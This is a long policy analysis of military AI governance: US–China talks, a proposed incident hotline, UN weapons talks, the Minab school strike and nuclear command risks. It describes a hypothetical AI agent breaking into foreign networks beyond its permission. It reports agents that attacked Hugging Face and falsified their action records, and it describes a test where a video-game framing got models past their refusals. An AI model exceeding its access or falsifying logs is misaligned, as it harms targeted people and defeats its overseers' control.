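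Jiang proposes explicit red lines barring AI from deciding independently to use nuclear weapons, which restates the 2024 commitment, and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, which goes beyond it. Jiang also wants protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

The nuclear red lines are probably the easiest to agree on, since neither government gains anything if a machine attacks the other's nuclear command without orders. Protecting civilian infrastructure will be harder. According to CSIS, Trump said after the May summit that he had raised cybersecurity with Xi and that Xi had talked about American attacks. To agree on who may start cyber operations, each side would have to discuss activities that governments normally keep secret.

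Jiang's third proposal is a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. Without one, both armies could sincerely say that humans were in control, even if one required an officer's approval only for a whole mission and the other required it for each target.

The experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue needed two parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, to understand precisely what the other side meant by its terms, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. If specialists who have talked since 2019 need separate glossaries, governments are unlikely to agree quickly on the most disputed term, "control". They could start with a few examples of what does not count as control.

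### How a hotline would work

Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, before the other treated it as deliberate.

Suppose that an American AI agent guards a military network. It traces an intrusion to servers in China, breaks into them without permission and from there reaches a network that serves Chinese missile units. Chinese monitoring software detects the break-in. With a working hotline, the next hour might go as follows:

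1. American engineers see in the agent's logs that it has left the network it was guarding. They shut it down and alert a duty officer.
2. The duty officer contacts a Chinese counterpart, says that nobody authorised the operation, and gives the time it began and the addresses it came from.
3. The Chinese officer acknowledges the message, compares those details with Chinese records and advises commanders to hold back any retaliation, including automated responses.
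4. The American side confirms that the agent has stopped, and both officers stay in contact while engineers look for copies or damage.

Each step could fail. The engineers might not notice in time, or the logs might be wrong. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek translation of his *Foreign Affairs* essay, Robert Trager of Oxford University writes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 found a way to falsify the records of their actions. And if a Chinese defensive system strikes back within seconds, the call will come too late. A hotline therefore depends partly on a rule like Sisson's, which would keep a person between the alarm and the counterattack.

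The Chinese officer might also not answer. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts about the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until top leaders have decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer", The Straits Times reported. The officers in the example above have only minutes. The two governments could reduce this problem by authorising duty officers in advance to acknowledge a message and exchange technical details without discussing politics.

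Finally, the Chinese side might not believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. An apology is easy to fake, but a list of addresses and times that matches China's own records, followed by an end to the intrusion, is at least some evidence of good faith. But the list may also reveal how the American system works, which will make officers reluctant to send it.

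It is unclear whether the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September would handle a case like this. Bessent described it as a way to send rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would operate each end of the channel. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who called a hotline "a step in the right direction" and was thinking of runaway agents like OpenAI's.

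A line between finance officials might be enough for a company's agent that got into a foreign database, but it is less suitable for the missile network, where officers need to reach other officers. Jiang's military hotline would let them do that, and the two militaries already have a working group on crisis communication where they could discuss it. The group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The simplest solution may be to add AI incidents to the memorandum that the two militaries have promised to conclude.

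### China's wider position

China does not regard talks with Washington as a substitute for international rules. When the Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN. That October, China published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which backs discussions at the UN on an international institution for AI and puts equal emphasis on development and security.

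China's main text on military AI is a position paper from December 2021, in which it asked countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. The Straits Times reported that Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, made similar points at a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 and added that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation.

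For China, "equal emphasis" means in practice that governments should not use safety as a pretext for technological barriers, especially American limits on the sale of advanced chips. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad.

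This position appeals to many developing countries, which also want access to the technology. It also suits China, because discussion among all UN members puts pressure on the country that is ahead, and talks by consensus let China block any limit it dislikes. Meanwhile, China's own army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

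China's support for the UN may still be sincere, but its votes are a better guide to its position than its speeches. China abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons and did not endorse the last two REAIM documents.

The United States and China are willing to talk to each other directly about AI, although the United States rejects global governance through the UN and China will not accept standards that Washington and its allies write. Xi said in September that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China did too. The two countries are therefore likely to agree on ways to avoid accidents long before they agree on limits.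 Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times.

### Rules for everyone, made by two

Other countries have good reason to worry about a private arrangement between the two strongest powers. Miailhe notes that many "middle powers" want a say in standards that will shape their societies but lack the computing power to build rival models. The five official nuclear powers already hold closed consultations on AI that exclude other states, Pravda.Ru reported, citing the Arms Control Association. According to the same report, no nuclear-armed state supported the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on human control of nuclear command systems.

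How much an agreement between the United States and China affects other countries depends on what it covers. A hotline would impose nothing on countries such as Brazil or Kenya, and a promise not to let AI attack nuclear command systems would make those countries safer. But if the two powers agreed on a weak definition of human control, everyone else would have to live with it. American and Chinese companies would presumably design weapons to meet that definition and sell them abroad, and diplomats in Geneva would find it hard to agree on anything stricter.

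The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 supports both sides of the argument. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together before taking it to other governments, which won some changes, including a promise of talks on nuclear disarmament. Nearly every country joined, but many still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise. A US–China text could follow a similar route through the UN, and other states would have most influence if they saw it before the two had settled the wording. *Preventing Blind Trust* (*Modern Diplomacy*, 2025) makes the optimistic case that a joint declaration by Trump and Xi on human judgement would give global efforts new momentum.

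Trager is more doubtful. He thinks mutual distrust has overshadowed the talks and makes a binding treaty on the pace of AI development unlikely for now. He proposes a new international body to set standards for AI, modelled partly on the bodies that govern global finance. This body could give other countries a voice from the start, but it would have no obvious authority over armies.

### Promises that nobody wrote down

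An unwritten understanding is easy to deny. If a Chinese system launched an attack on its own, Beijing could point out that its summary of the Shenzhen meeting mentions human control of AI only in general terms and records no agreement on military decisions. China has called elsewhere for weapons to stay under human control, but as a general principle rather than a promise to Washington. The United States could likewise choose whichever of Bessent's two versions suited it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

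Two governments can also publish different accounts of the same meeting. In a minor example, the White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's list of the summit's results uses "AI" throughout and mentions no such agreement.

Informal steps still have value. China announced the AI dialogue without a matching statement from Washington, but four months later both governments had confirmed it in writing. The understanding on military decisions might develop in the same way. Miailhe points to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which set no binding limits on harmful chemicals but led within two years to the Montreal Protocol, which did. The comparison is optimistic, because no army depended on those chemicals for an advantage over its rivals.

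A more serious weakness is that the arrangement depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Even formal channels have closed during disputes. The two militaries have met since 1998 to prevent accidents at sea and in the air, but the meetings stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. An AI hotline that either side could suspend in protest would be least reliable in the crises it was meant for.

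The two governments could fix part of this with little effort by publishing one sentence on military decisions in English and Chinese and promising to keep the incident channel open during disputes. The action plan they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up, for a relationship of "strategic stability", would be a natural place for both measures. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026.

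## What human control requires and whether existing law secures it

Nearly every government in this debate accepts that humans must control the use of force. Russia accepts this, as do the states that endorsed the A Coruña principles, and Trump and Xi reportedly agreed on a version of it in Shenzhen. Governments disagree about what a person must know and do before a strike counts as that person's decision. If existing law already specifies this, a treaty would add fairly little.

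### How existing law applies to an AI-assisted strike

The law of armed conflict does not use the phrase "human control". But the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks can perform their duties under it only if they understand what they are attacking. Suppose that an army uses a decision-support system to look for command posts in an enemy city, and the software recommends striking a two-storey building. Different duties apply as the strike moves forward:

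1. The software combines satellite images, intercepted calls and older target lists. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the building is a military target. If their newest image is five years old, they have verified only what the building used to be.
2. The software compares the building with patterns in its data and gives it a score. Such outputs are inherently probabilistic, as Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) stresses. The law allows attacks only on military targets, and in case of doubt about a school or a home, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions tells attackers to presume that it is civilian. A score of 85% does not tell an officer what the other 15% consists of.
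3. Someone estimates the harm to civilians and weighs it against the expected military advantage. Software can help count the people likely to be inside, but no formula converts lives into military advantage, so an officer has to judge.
4. An officer approves or rejects the strike. Lawyers would later assess this decision by what a reasonable commander could have known at the time, and not by the result.
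5. The army must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. An analyst who labelled the bus correctly in the morning could be wrong by the afternoon.

These rules are demanding, but what is "feasible" or "reasonable" depends on the circumstances. A ship's crew has seconds to react to a missile, while staff planning an attack on a fixed building may have weeks. Governments that oppose new rules value this flexibility, and a fixed minimum time per target would make no sense for the ship. But commanders help to create the circumstances. If they order a thousand strikes in a day, a junior officer with two minutes per target may do everything feasible in that time and still check almost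 nothing. The duty to take precautions is probably better read as also binding the people who set the pace. Proving that they broke it would require internal records, which armies rarely release.

Article 36 of the protocol requires national legal reviews, which should catch some problems before any strike. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

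AI makes such reviews harder. Engineers can measure the accuracy of an artillery shell on a test range and expect the next shell from the same factory to perform similarly, but the accuracy of targeting software depends on its training data and on where the army uses it, and can change with an update. A government might also decide that software that only recommends targets is not a "weapon, means or method of warfare", the phrase in Article 36, and skip the review. The article does not require governments to publish their findings, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a review took place or how thorough it was.

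### The expert group and its working definition

Since 2014, CCW members have discussed whether autonomous weapons need more specific rules, and in 2016 they created the expert group, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru. In 2023 the group concluded that states should limit the types of target these weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations, and should train the people who operate them (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

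Later that year CCW members gave the group a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Under this wording, supporters of a treaty could treat the work as a first draft and opponents could treat it as a discussion paper. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* reports that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told diplomats in September 2026 that the group had then met formally for 30 days over three years.

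The group spent much of that time on the definition. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The group's draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, made that word much less restrictive by including systems that an army could use only to damage objects. It described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

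According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said on the last day of the talks that the final version should be read as covering systems based on what they are capable of doing. The purpose a system was designed for and its primary function do not matter, although some delegations had proposed definitions in those terms. A ship's gun with a fully automatic mode would therefore presumably count even if its crew normally fires it by hand.

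He also explained how much choice a person can leave to the machine. If officers have identified a particular formation, say six tanks on a certain road, they have chosen a "specific group of targets" themselves. If they send a drone to look for tanks and it selects which objects to attack, the drone falls within the definition. Without this distinction, an army could claim that a person had selected the target just by typing "tanks".

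A decision-support system stays outside the definition, because a person formally makes the choice.

### What the September report kept and what it lost

The group still had a fairly detailed text two days before the end. In United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, In den Bosch explains why he had just deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations, so he left the matter for possible negotiations.

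Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against further deletions. The American delegate thought the text was well balanced overall and described the work left as a technical exercise in stating the law accurately.

Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The Washington Post, as quoted by Lenta.ru, reported that the edits on the last day came so fast that smaller delegations felt dizzy. In den Bosch suggested stopping the clock, a diplomatic device for finishing after a deadline, and the group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September.

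| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Based on what a system can do | Kept |
| Human role | Human judgement and control, with specific measures | Requirement kept; human review of targets that AI selects reportedly removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Required | References removed; people must still be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
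| Applicable law | International law generally | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | Mentioned | Removed |
| Design and development | Covered | References removed |
| Only targets that are military by nature | Present in December 2025 | Already gone from the July 2026 draft |

Human Rights Watch lists most of the deletions and blames Russia and the United States, among others. The Washington Post reported the removal of human review, as summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Human Rights Watch does not list that deletion, and In den Bosch said the report still specifies how people should exercise control and judgement. The group therefore seems to have kept the general requirement for human control but lost one of the most concrete ways of meeting it.

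Earlier in the week, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had listed measures in the draft, including oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on the time, area and number of attacks, a way to deactivate the weapon, and a requirement that only a human could change its targets or mission. The organisation also asked delegates to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". On the last day, Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment", which suggests that delegates had not made the change. An army could read that phrase as allowing software to provide some of the control.

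The words about reliability were meant to support the draft's prohibition on using an autonomous weapon if its user could not anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC considered the passages on predictability and testing essential to making that prohibition work. If a drone correctly identifies military trucks 95% of the time in open desert but only 60% of the time in a town, a commander who has seen only the desert results cannot anticipate what it will do in the town. The final report still expects people to be able to understand a weapon's effects, so a conscientious army would run the tests anyway, but a less careful one can more easily claim to understand its weapon without knowing how often it makes mistakes.

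Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, defended the changes, telling Lenta.ru that the United States and Russia were removing value judgements and bringing the text into line with humanitarian law. He asked how anyone would turn respect for human dignity into specific treaty provisions. That is a fair question about the passages on ethics, but it does not explain the deletions on reliability, which engineers can measure.

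Those who see the report as progress can point out that the United States, Russia and China all accepted it. For the first time, CCW members share a working definition of these weapons and have agreed that their use requires some form of control and human judgement. In den Bosch called this "a monumental result". Even Austria, which was disappointed, said the common understanding on core elements was no minor feat.

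But states can accept the report without changing what they do. Türkiye stated for the record that, in its view, "must" in the text only restates a state's existing obligations, and the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. Postnikov, the Russian arms control official who considers existing law sufficient, told Interfax that the report fully reflected Russia's priorities. The report therefore improves the vocabulary considerably, but it does little to restrain armies that were not already restraining themselves.

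### The Review Conference

The experts asked the CCW's November 2026 Review Conference to endorse their elements and decide the group's next steps. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced organisers to cancel several formal meetings early in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Anews reported that procedural disputes also kept members from reviewing how states carry out the convention's existing rules, which disappointed Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. On the final night, negotiators spent hours on a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

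The outcome was the two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. The new mandate goes a little further, because the group must now work on an instrument rather than only elements of one. Nakamitsu said that the path to a binding text was "still open". A diplomat from a country that favours new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse, according to the Greek site InfoCom. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia.

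Armies will therefore operate under existing law and their own policies until at least 2028. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides some evidence of how well those laws and policies work.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The American military relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by the US company Palantir. Maven merges data from many sources, and senior US officials said the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Al Jazeera's *Can AI systems make moral decisions in war?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

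If one team had reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, it would have had 1.44 minutes to check each one. Ten teams would have had 14.4 minutes per target. These team numbers are assumptions, since the Pentagon has not published the real one. To give every target a full hour, the military would have needed about 42 teams working around the clock.

The pace slowed later. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. On the same assumptions, one team would have had about 4.2 minutes per target, and ten teams would have had about 42 minutes each.

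These figures do not show how long anyone spent on a target. Staff can prepare strikes on fixed buildings months before a war, and a single military base may contain dozens of targets that one team reviews together. But a file prepared in advance may be out of date by the day of the attack.

Something like this appears to have happened in Minab, a city in southern Iran. On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, which was next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards but had been separated from it by a wall for years. Iran says at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026). Other counts range from just over 150 to 175.

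Investigations by the BBC, NPR, CBC and the New York Times concluded that American forces most likely carried out the strike, as Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports. The New York Times also reported that a preliminary military inquiry blamed outdated intelligence.

AI's part in the strike is much less clear. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian article, cites a Bloomberg report that excessive reliance on Maven contributed along with the old data. But no official finding shows whether Maven recommended the school or whether officers would have struck it without the software. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Militaries made this kind of mistake before they had such software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy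 in Belgrade after intelligence staff used outdated maps and databases to locate a different target.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Washington Post reported in March that the military had integrated Anthropic's model Claude into Maven. Neither company answered questions from the news agency AFP at the time, according to SpaceWar. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web.

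If Amodei is right about the final decision, a person approved the attack on the school. Iran Chamber Society's *AI international law and the Minab test* argues that a basic check like those some news organisations later made would quickly have removed any doubt about the building. The duty to verify targets already required such a check if it was feasible, and journalists managed it with far fewer resources than the Pentagon has. More time with the same file might not have helped the officer, who also needed newer information.

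Amodei's answer also suggests that accountability will be difficult, because Anthropic supplied a component of the system and apparently could not tell whether that component had contributed to the deaths. An earlier case shows that armies can be slow to acknowledge even a single death. In 2024 a senior American technology officer said that algorithms had helped find the targets of strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon admitted only later, in a quietly released review, that the strikes had killed a civilian, whom the monitoring group Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. That admission does not show that the algorithms caused his death.

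Shortly before the war, Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology because it feared mass surveillance of Americans and use in autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products but gave the Pentagon six months to replace them, so the military could keep using Claude during the war, according to Common Dreams. Anthropic's limit did not rule out Maven, which was not an autonomous weapon. *Testing the Limits* (Dorsey 2026), written with a former OpenAI staff member, argues that such "red lines" set a very low bar because they draw attention away from the software that selects and prioritises targets today.

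### How AI models mark targets

In November 2026, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, a San Francisco evaluation company, tested how readily 14 general-purpose AI models from eight companies pick out military targets. They asked the models to draw boxes around military targets in about 200 views from attack, bomber and reconnaissance drones over a virtual battlefield set in eastern Ukraine. They also used real drone footage and satellite photographs of Minab from 2024 and 2025, one of which showed children in a playground.

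Most models did as the researchers asked. When asked plainly, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79% of its responses to the drone scenes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 73% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71%, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Some of the others often declined but usually complied when the researchers described the exercise as a video game, which raised the rate from 6% to 92% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 17% to 90% for its GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 36% to 82% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. No automated filter blocked a request.

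The scenes contained real military objects, so marking a target was not in itself an error. More seriously, models also marked ambulances, medical staff, civilians and surrendering soldiers. On the Minab photographs, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of ordinary trials. That was at least twice the rate of any other company's model, and OpenAI's three models never marked it.

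The photographs were recent, so outdated imagery cannot explain these errors. Better data might therefore not have been enough for an army that relied on Opus 5.5 to interpret it. However, OpenAI's results suggest that a second model could be a useful check, since disagreement between the two would give an officer a reason to look more closely.

The models usually refused to decide on a strike, so the researchers mostly did not ask them to, according to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*. The researchers instead asked smaller questions, such as whether people were visible in an image, and in some simulations then showed the model the results of a hypothetical strike. After one such sequence, which ended with explosives hitting two small children, Opus 5.5 wrote that "my answers appear to be serving as the confirmation step before strikes on people"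 (NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*). A model that refuses to choose whom to attack can therefore still make most of the judgments behind that choice when asked for them separately.

Anthropic replied that the examples clearly broke its rules and that the test measured image recognition, not how Claude performs in a real operation. The second point has some merit, because Vals tested commercial models and armies may have different versions. Vals also instructed the models to find military targets, which encouraged them to find some. Vals noted that these models are still too slow, and drones' onboard computers too limited, for easy use in real-time targeting. It was more worried about people using them to label large amounts of combat video to train faster targeting systems. Researchers would also need to show the same images to trained human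 analysts to learn whether such models would make an army's targeting worse.

The test is perhaps most useful for weapons review because it shows how much behavior can change between versions of a model. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. A lawyer who had approved targeting software built on the older Claude would have learned very little about the newer one. Reviews under Article 36 can deal with this only if armies repeat them, with fresh tests, whenever the underlying model changes.

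### When approval amounts to control

An officer who approves a strike has effective control only if they could realistically have stopped a bad one. This takes time, and during the war in Gaza, Israeli soldiers reportedly sometimes had only 20 seconds to validate a target. It also takes information independent of the system under review. An officer who checks a recommendation against the same old photograph that produced it will probably confirm any mistake the photograph caused. The officer also needs to know how often the software is wrong in similar conditions, and must be free to reject its advice without having to justify every delay.

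Minab fits this account, although the evidence is too thin to prove it. Someone apparently gave formal approval, and the school was still hit. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how long that person had to decide or what was on the screen.

Russia and the United States are right that existing law already points towards effective control, because an officer without time or independent information can hardly verify a target or judge proportionality. But the law does not specify what a proper check consists of, and it leaves each army to investigate itself. More specific rules could require staff to record the date of every image, consult a second source before striking any building near a school or hospital, and repeat their tests after every software update. An army could adopt all of these rules on its own, and they would cost little compared with Maven.

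The treaty that most campaigners want would not require them for a system like Maven, and the new Geneva mandate has the same limit. Even if its two years of work succeed completely, an army could still approve a thousand recommendations a day, and the resulting instrument would set no standard for how carefully anyone had to review them.

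## The most dangerous scenarios and the measures meant to prevent them

The strike on the school in Minab hit a single site, but other failures of military AI could start a war or widen one. In 2024 a General Assembly committee named several such risks, including miscalculation, escalation and the spread of military AI to non-state groups, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The committee did not mention AI systems that act against their operators' instructions, a danger the Security Council did not specifically take up until September 2026.

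Most of these dangers existed before AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) concludes that AI changes the speed, scale and complexity of existing risks and how they interact. If so, governments can adapt some existing safeguards, provided they know which step in a chain of events each safeguard would stop.

### A false warning of nuclear attack

A nuclear command system includes the sensors, networks and procedures through which a government detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its forces. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, describe several weaknesses that AI could bring into such a system. Together they could produce a chain like this:

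1. Software that combines radar and satellite data classifies a harmless event as a missile launch. There is little real data to train or test it on, so software that did well in simulations may fail in practice. An adversary may also have tampered with the training data.
2. The officers on duty accept the warning, because they are under pressure and the software seems more objective than a colleague's opinion.
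3. A leader learns that missiles may land within minutes and has to choose between firing now and possibly losing the weapons on the ground.
4. The leader orders a launch.

The evidence for this chain is indirect, since governments keep these systems secret and nobody has publicly documented an AI error that came close to causing a launch. But warning systems have failed without AI. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles after its satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. If software had merged all the data into a single high-confidence score, an officer might have found it harder to notice such an inconsistency.

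Leaders may also have less time to decide in future for reasons unrelated to AI. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) summarises findings by the Stockholm institute SIPRI that China has worked on systems that would let it launch on warning, before enemy missiles land. SIPRI also estimated that India had twelve warheads regularly deployed on missiles in January 2026, up from none a year earlier.

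Most governments would start with a rule that only humans may decide to launch. This would stop a machine from starting a nuclear war by itself, but it would not break the chain above, in which a person gives the order. Technical safeguards have similar limits. Pravda.Ru, which does not name the experts behind the proposals, lists three:

- **Physical separation:** launch systems have no connection to any network that runs analytical AI, so the AI cannot send them a command.
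- **One-way links:** intelligence reaches the command centre through "data diodes", hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, and a human operator handles it on arrival. An intruder in the intelligence network would get nothing back from the command centre.
- **Two-key systems:** two people must authorise a launch mechanically, so neither a single officer nor a piece of software can do it alone.

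Some power stations already use one-way data links, called data diodes, and American missile crews have long needed two officers to turn their keys together. These measures protect well against intruders and unauthorised launches. But a data diode lets through false warnings as well as true ones, and two officers will turn their keys on a valid order even if it was based on a false warning.

To prevent this, a government would need to catch the error before it reached the leader. It could require confirmation from a second type of sensor whose data the AI had not processed, and adopt a policy of never launching on a warning alone. At a 2025 event co-organised by the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, the former US senator Sam Nunn and the former Pentagon official Deborah Rosenblum urged nuclear-armed states to review the assumptions behind their command systems while modernising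 them. Each government could do this alone, without having to trust its rivals or show them anything.

### Resolution 80/23 and the nuclear-armed states

The General Assembly first dealt with AI in nuclear command in resolution 80/23, which Mexico proposed and the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use autonomously. The resolution is not binding, but it covers more than the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, which concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

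The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The table lists the reasons seven of them gave.

| State | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text says too little about AI's potential benefits |
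| Russia | Against | The nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers |
| India | Abstained | States lack a common understanding of the concepts, AI could improve command systems, and nobody should stigmatise a whole technology |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text ignores risks outside command systems and differences between countries' practices |

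France gave the Western explanation on behalf of all three governments in its *Explanation of vote* (2025). India's explanation is in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), and Mennesson and Harjani report the others.

The Western objection has some basis, because AI might also help officers recognise a false alarm. Switzerland voted for the text but wished it had said more about how AI could lower the risk of nuclear war. It thought one passage might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause a nuclear incident. Still, the lack of a passage on benefits is a fairly weak reason to vote against a recommendation. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct. Egypt complained that Mexico had already made the text much less ambitious in order to win their support, which they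 still withheld.

The countries disagree less over substance than their votes suggest. In the same explanation, France, Britain and the United States repeated their commitment to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" a decision presumably includes warning a leader of an attack, so this promise would cover the software in the chain above. India also said humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. But none of the four explained how much checking a human has to do.

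Talks since then have not settled whether humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that numerous participants in the informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in 2026 said humans must decide on nuclear use, but Russia opposed binding measures of any kind. In December 2026, 75 countries that support the 2021 treaty banning nuclear weapons met and called for those weapons to stay fully under human control, according to ETV Bharat. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

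### Pakistan's two demands and the talks among the five powers

Pakistan raised the subject again in the Security Council on 24 November 2026. Its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that decisions on nuclear use must remain under human control and that states must never use AI to target nuclear command systems, Anews reported. The second demand addresses a danger that resolution 80/23 does not cover. Even a careful government might launch by mistake if an attack disabled its warning system and led it to expect missiles next.

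A rule against attacking command systems would not depend on how well anyone's software worked. India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. They could add a promise not to attack command systems, though neither would want to list where those systems are.

Russia would prefer the P5 process, the closed talks among the five recognised nuclear powers, to the General Assembly. The European Leadership Network found that Russia, and to a lesser extent China, had resisted additional measures to reduce nuclear risks but had recently been willing to discuss specific tools. The five mostly explain their nuclear doctrines to each other in formal presentations, which do little to test how one government might misread another.

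Relations among the five were poor in 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February. On 22 May the five-yearly conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, but this time several countries were prepared to do so, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

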